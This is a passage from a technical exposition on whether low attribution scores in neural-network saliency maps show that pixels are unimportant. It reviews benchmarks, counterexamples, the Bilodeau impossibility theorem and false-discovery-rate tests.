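| Integrated Gradients | 0.97 / 0.92 | 0.81 / 0.94 | 0.90 / 0.86 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute values | 0.97 / 0.99 | 0.79 / 0.97 | 0.89 / 0.98 |
| LIME | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.78 / 0.94 | 0.85 / 0.96 |
| GradCAM | 0.87 / 0.97 | 0.74 / 0.74 | 0.91 / 0.67 |
| RISE | 0.84 / 0.73 | 0.63 / 0.75 | 0.83 / 0.71 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.94 / 0.71 | 0.54 / 0.61 | 0.43 / 0.59 |

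The rank correlation between the two measures is 0.84 for ResNet-50, but 0.38 for VGG16 and 0.26 for the transformer. These are rough estimates because they are based on only six methods. Small gaps between methods are also unreliable, since switching to a larger test set changed some specificity values by up to 0.058.

But some of the differences are too large to dismiss. On the transformer, GradCAM has the highest specificity of the six, yet deleting the parts it does not flag changes the prediction for a third of the images. It rarely flags an unimportant part but often misses parts that affect the prediction. The absolute values of Integrated Gradients are better for choosing which parts to discard, because they have nearly the same specificity and deleting the parts they do not flag preserves the prediction in 98% of cases.

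In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the patch test agreed better with the removal of low-scoring pixels than with the removal of high-scoring ones. Of the seven methods they tested, RectGrad, which they introduced, and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its value for a reference input, put the least score on the random patch. New networks trained on images without the lowest-scoring pixels also lost the least accuracy when these two methods scored the pixels. The losses, measured as the area over the accuracy curve, were 0.338 for RectGrad and 0.393 for DeepLIFT, compared with 0.418 to 0.446 for the other five methods and 0.444 for a random order. When the highest-scoring pixels were removed instead, RectGrad still ranked first, but DeepLIFT ranked fifth.

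AttributionLab gives a less encouraging result. Zhang and colleagues ranked attribution methods by their agreement with the known answer, and again by each of three removal tests, using two versions of the network. In one version, colours that the network was not designed for affect the output unpredictably, much as unfamiliar inputs can in a trained network. In the other, they have no effect. The figures are rank correlations between each removal test's ranking and the ranking by the known answer.

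| Removal test | Unfamiliar colours have unpredictable effects | Unfamiliar colours have no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion (MoRF) | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The unfamiliar colours most affect insertion, which is equivalent to LeRF over the full range with the same replacement values. They make its ranking practically unrelated to the correct one. Even when those colours have no effect, the correlation reaches only 0.42, so artefacts cannot explain the remaining disagreement. One likely cause is that insertion uses only the order of the pixels, while precision and recall here also depend on the size of their scores.

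The tests with known regions also give conflicting results. GradCAM was among the best methods in BAM but gave a high score to a disconnected cell in DiFull. Integrated Gradients was nearly perfect in DiFull but often highlighted BAM's adjusted dog. A disconnected cell is a different kind of irrelevant region from an object that the network processes without changing its answer, and a method can handle one well and the other badly.

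Zhang and colleagues point out that a single failure refutes the claim that a method works for every network of a given type, but a pass does not prove it. Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before analysing the network of interest, researchers train a similar network that has to use a known feature and check whether the method finds that feature. To test claims about low-scoring pixels, this trial should also include a region that the network is known to ignore, preferably one as conspicuous as the features it uses.

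## What a low score can prove

Unlike a test with a known irrelevant region, which covers only one network at a time, a theorem can cover every network of a given type. However, the best-known guarantee about low scores is that unimportant pixels receive them. Someone who wants to ignore the low-scoring pixels of a map needs the converse, that pixels with low scores are unimportant.

The guarantee is that an input on which the network never depends gets a score of zero. Taimeskhanov and Garreau write it as

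$$\big(f(x) = f(x^{(v,j)}) \text{ for all } x \text{ and } v\big) \implies \big(\phi(x,f)_j = 0 \text{ for all } x\big)$$

where $\phi(x,f)_j$ is the score of input $j$ and $x^{(v,j)}$ is $x$ with its $j$-th value replaced by $v$. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and interventional SHAP all satisfy this. Viewers of a map rely on the converse, that a score of zero means the network does not depend on the input, and the converse does not follow. A method that scored every pixel of every image zero would meet the guarantee perfectly.

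Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's other requirement comes closer to guaranteeing that a feature with a zero score is unimportant. As *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* restates it, if an input differs from the baseline in a single feature and that feature scores zero, the two predictions must be the same. But a photograph differs from a black baseline in thousands of pixels, so the condition hardly ever applies.

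### Two misleading zeros

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* discusses the function $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises until $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so a gradient map gives the only input a score of 0. The exact decomposition behind FullGrad accounts for the output, but it assigns all of it to the leading constant 1 in the formula and also gives the input a score of 0. A removal test that replaces the input with 0 would reveal the error, because the output would fall from 1 to 0.

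Removing an input that scores low doesn't always reveal whether the function depends on it. Take $f(x) = x^2 - x$ at $x = 1$, with 0 as the baseline. Both $f(1)$ and $f(0)$ are 0, so any method whose scores must sum to $f(x) - f(0)$ gives the input a score of 0. Removing the input by setting it to 0 doesn't change the output either. Yet $f(0.5) = -0.25$, so the function does depend on its input. The map and the removal test both miss this because they compare only the two end points.

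The same thing can happen to one pixel among many. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that if a model uses only input $j$, a method with this summation property and the zero guarantee must give that input $f(x_j) - f(x'_j)$, where $x'_j$ is its baseline value, and every other input 0. The problem can also occur without a polynomial, since a small ReLU network can compute $-x + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$, which is 0 at both 0 and 1 but −0.5 halfway between them.

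### A score of zero on every image

A feature can have a SHAP score of zero on every example in a dataset and still be unsafe to discard, as Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) show in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*. In their example, the data lie on a ring in the plane. The first feature's SHAP score is 0 everywhere on the ring, although the function varies with that feature there.

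This is possible because interventional SHAP fills in missing features without regard to the known ones, so it evaluates the function on mixtures of data points. Many of these mixtures fall off the ring, where there are no real data points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a linear program to choose the function's values outside the ring so that the scores on the ring cancelled to 0.

Their remedy is to compute the scores on those mixtures too, using the extended support, which is the set of inputs in which every feature ranges over its own values independently of the others. They prove that a feature's SHAP score is 0 on the whole extended support if and only if the function's output there does not depend on that feature. Zero scores can therefore prove that a feature is unimportant, but only if they cover every point of a set much larger than the data.

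The extended support also deals with identical copies of a feature. In the data, either copy is dispensable only as long as the other remains. On the extended support, the copies vary separately, and features that are dispensable individually are also dispensable together.

For scores that are small but not zero, Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove bounds on the effect of removing the feature, provided the scores are computed on the extended distribution. In practice, this means shuffling each column of the data table separately before computing the scores. The bounds hold even for KernelSHAP, the usual approximation of SHAP, however poorly it approximates the true values.

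That step is simple for a table of patient records, but for photographs it would produce images in which every pixel comes from a different picture. Only a tiny fraction of such images are real photographs. An exact zero over the whole set would still apply to them, but a small average over shuffled images is weak evidence about any photograph. The result also concerns a pixel position across all images, while an attribution map explains one output for one image.

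### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues ask what a user can safely conclude from the scores for a single input. Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and a reference value, which is either the output for a baseline or the average output over reference data. A method is linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of its scores for each model.

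The user wants to decide between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near the input. For example, $H_0$ might be that the output stays the same when a certain pixel changes a little, and $H_1$ that it rises. Let $h(a)$ be the probability that the user rejects $H_0$ after seeing the scores $a$. The test's guaranteed specificity and sensitivity are then

$$\text{specificity} = \inf_{f \in H_0} \big(1 - h(\phi(x,f))\big) \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \inf_{f \in H_1} h(\phi(x,f))$$

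where "inf" stands for the lowest value over all models that fit the hypothesis. The theorem is that if the class of models is rich enough,

$$\text{sensitivity} \leq 1 - \text{specificity}$$

for every test that uses only the scores.

A user can reach this limit without looking at the model. If the user rejects $H_0$ with probability $t$ regardless of the scores, the sensitivity is $t$ and the specificity is $1 - t$. No rule for interpreting the scores can guarantee a better combination of sensitivity and specificity.

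Two models can behave differently near the input and still have the same scores. If one satisfies $H_0$, the other satisfies $H_1$, and both have the scores $a$, the user must treat them alike. The specificity is then at most $1 - h(a)$ and the sensitivity at most $h(a)$, so their sum is at most 1. It remains to show that such a pair exists.

With one input at $x = 1$ and a baseline of 0, the constant function $f(x) = 0$ and the earlier $f(x) = x^2 - x$ are such a pair. Both have a score of 0, but at $x = 1$ the constant is flat and the other function is rising. The same problem occurs with high scores. The functions $5x$ and $10x - 10\,\text{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$ both have a score of 5, but the second is flat above $x = 0.5$. In a sum of one-input functions, SHAP and Integrated Gradients score each input by how much its own term changes from the baseline, so the scores of all the other inputs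 can match as well.

The richness assumption guarantees that the class contains such pairs. It requires, roughly, that a model's behaviour near the input does not determine its values further away, and neural networks easily meet this condition. Completeness then makes the scores depend on those distant values, even though the user wants to know what happens near the input.

Srinivas and Fleuret give an example in which this reverses the ranking of two inputs. Their function equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when neither input exceeds 1, and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both do. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ a score of 10 and $x_2$ a score of 6 at the point (4, 4), but 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5). At both points, the output responds three times as strongly to $x_1$ as to $x_2$. $x_2$ scores higher at (1.5, 1.5) because most of the path from the baseline runs through the region where $x_2$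 has the larger weight.

They call a map complete if one can recover the network's output from the map and the input. They also prove that no complete map can be constant within each region where the network is linear, because a linear function of $D$ pixels has $D$ weights and a constant, and $D$ scores cannot encode $D + 1$ independent numbers.

### How far the theorem reaches

Bilodeau and colleagues published the theorem in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in January 2024. It concerns the worst models in the class, and a method can do much better on the networks that people train. To see how methods do in practice, the team ran experiments on eight datasets and plotted sensitivity against 1 − specificity, where random guessing lies on the diagonal. They give only the curves, not the areas under them, so the experiments provide no figure for how far a method is from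 guessing on a typical network.

They do show that even for simple polynomials of the form $ax^n - x$, the score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. For $x^2 - x$ with a baseline of 0, the score is negative for every input between 0 and 1, but the output rises with the input above 0.5. A user who took the sign as the direction of the local effect would be wrong for half of that range.

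In a less flexible class, a zero can be informative. A complete, linear method with the zero guarantee gives each input of a linear model the score $w_j(x_j - x'_j)$, so a zero means that either the weight is zero or the pixel equals its baseline value. Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend this to models that are nearly linear. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the scores change at most $L$ times as much as the model does, the scores differ from a gradient times $(x - x')$ by at most

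$$\frac{L\,d\,M}{2}$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs and $M$ is the model's greatest curvature. The bound grows with the number of pixels. For a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels with $L = 1$, even a curvature of 0.0001 allows an error of 2.5, which is far too much to certify a score near zero.

What a low score can prove also depends on the user's question. In the one-input examples, a complete score is exactly the amount the output changes when the input is set to its baseline value, so it fully answers a question about that change. The theorem applies to questions about the network's behaviour near the image, which can't be determined from the outputs at the image and the baseline alone.

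The theorem covers only methods that are both complete and linear. It does not cover the plain gradient, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove can succeed for very small changes to the input. In the first example, the gradient is zero at $x = 2$, which is correct for any change that keeps $x$ above 1. The theorem does not cover GradCAM or Guided Backpropagation either, but that does not guarantee that the pixels they score low are unimportant.

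### Tests that control false discoveries

The theorem limits what anyone can infer from scores alone, so it doesn't apply to a user who also runs the network on altered inputs. *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2019) turns such runs into a statistical procedure. For each region of an image, the null hypothesis is roughly that the output is no higher than one would expect if plausible but uninformative content filled the region. The procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the regions reported as important, or 1 − precision in the terms of the four-cell table.

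Their first procedure, the Interpretability Randomization Test, fills the region $K$ times and runs the network on each result. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of fillings with an output at least as high as the original}}{K + 1}$$

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for multiple tests, then sets how small a p-value must be for an input to be reported. In a simulation with 100 inputs, Burns and colleagues used a target rate of 0.2 and 100 fillings per input, which made the smallest possible p-value 1/101. With these settings, the procedure reports either no inputs or at least five, so if only three inputs matter, any it reports will include at least two false ones.

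Repeated filling is expensive when a deep generative model has to produce the content, and Burns and colleagues call thousands of runs per feature intractable. Their One-Shot Feature Test therefore fills each region once and records the difference $z$ between the original output and the new one. If a region has no effect, $z$ is as likely to be positive as negative, so the number of large negative differences shows how many large positive ones to expect by chance. The test reports the regions with $z \geq z^*$, for a threshold $z^*$ that satisfies

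$$\frac{1 + \text{number of regions with } z \leq -z^*}{\text{number of regions with } z \geq z^*} \leq \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the target rate. A recent paper, *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Model-Agnostic Importance Measures* (2026), estimates false discoveries from the same kind of count, comparing the features far below zero with those equally far above it.

The table shows the simulation results for the one-sided versions of both tests. Each cell gives the false discovery rate, followed by the share of important inputs found.

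| Inputs and model | Randomization test | One-shot test |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, step function | 0.002 / 0.393 | 0.006 / 0.836 |
| Independent, neural network | 0.139 / 0.979 | 0.212 / 0.962 |
| Correlated, step function | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.073 / 0.025 |
| Correlated, neural network | 0.129 / 0.716 | 0.142 / 0.611 |

The false discovery rate stayed near or below the target throughout. But with correlated inputs and the step function, the randomization test found none of the important inputs. Its false discovery rate was 0, yet a user who discarded everything the test did not report would discard every important input.

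Even in the better results, many important inputs go unreported. The neural network had 25 inputs, of which 7.5 were important on average. With correlated inputs, the randomization test missed 28% of the important ones, or about two of the roughly 19 inputs it left unreported. The simulation also counts an input as important only if its value is unusual. The network had learned to add up the absolute values of all 25 inputs, so it also used the "unimportant" ones. Burns and colleagues chose this definition because nearly any change to an input slightly alters a neural network's output, so a test for exact independence would always reject it.

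On photographs the guarantee is weaker. Burns and colleagues applied the one-shot test to Inception v3 on 50 ImageNet images, using an inpainting model to fill the regions and a target rate of 0.2. The test classified 72 of 222 hand-picked patches as important. Strict control requires independent tests, and for patches from several images the proven limit rises to the target multiplied by the largest number of patches in any image. With 222 patches in 50 images, at least one image had five or more, so the limit is at least 0.2 × 5 = 1, which every procedure satisfies. The simulations therefore support the test better than the theorem does.

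The test does not show that the other 150 patches are unimportant. It detected only patches that raise the class's logit, so it would miss evidence against the class. It also replaced one patch at a time, so it could miss two objects that can substitute for each other. The result also depends on what fills the replaced patch. In a picture of an airship, the inpainting model filled a piece of sky unrealistically, the class probability fell from 0.970 to 0.811, and the test classified the sky as important. When the patches were shifted one pixel diagonally, an average of 75% of the patches classified as important before or after the shift were classified as important both times.

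### Testing whether the low-scoring pixels do nothing

To support the claim that low-scoring pixels are unimportant, a test has to start from the assumption that they matter and reject it only on good evidence. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly once the user has a precise question, and they analyse how many queries this takes.

One way to test low-scoring pixels is to replace all of them at once with random values, repeatedly, and check whether the output ever changes by more than a chosen tolerance. If at least a share $p$ of such replacements exceed the tolerance, the probability that $n$ independent replacements all stay within it is at most $(1 - p)^n$. For $p = 0.01$, this falls below 5% at $n = 299$. A user who sees no change above the tolerance in 299 replacements can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of such replacements would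 produce one.

In the terms of the impossibility theorem, this test has a sensitivity of at least 0.95 for sets that matter in at least 1% of replacements, and a specificity of 1 for sets whose replacement never changes the output by more than the tolerance. These add up to at least 1.95. No test based on complete and linear scores can guarantee a sum above 1 for the local questions that the theorem covers. This test would also detect that $x^2 - x$ depends on $x$. If the replacements are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the tolerance is 0.1, about 77% of them change the output by more than the tolerance.

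The conclusion holds only for the kind of replacement the user sampled. No fixed number of queries can guarantee that the pixels have no effect at all, because an effect can be too rare for that many queries to find. Effects that depend on combinations of pixels take the most queries to find. The user can check whether the low-scoring pixels matter when others are missing by removing other pixels at random in each query. If an effect appears only when 20 particular pixels are gone, and each is missing half of the time, it shows up in about one query in a million. Finding it with 95% probability would take about 3.1 million queries.

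An attribution map can still save computation by helping the user choose which pixels to test. Testing one set takes 299 runs of the network, plus drawing the replacement pixels, while searching through all possible sets is infeasible. But the user has to choose the set before drawing the replacements. If the user picked pixels because they had little effect in a first round, and then counted that round as evidence, the pixels would look less important than they are.
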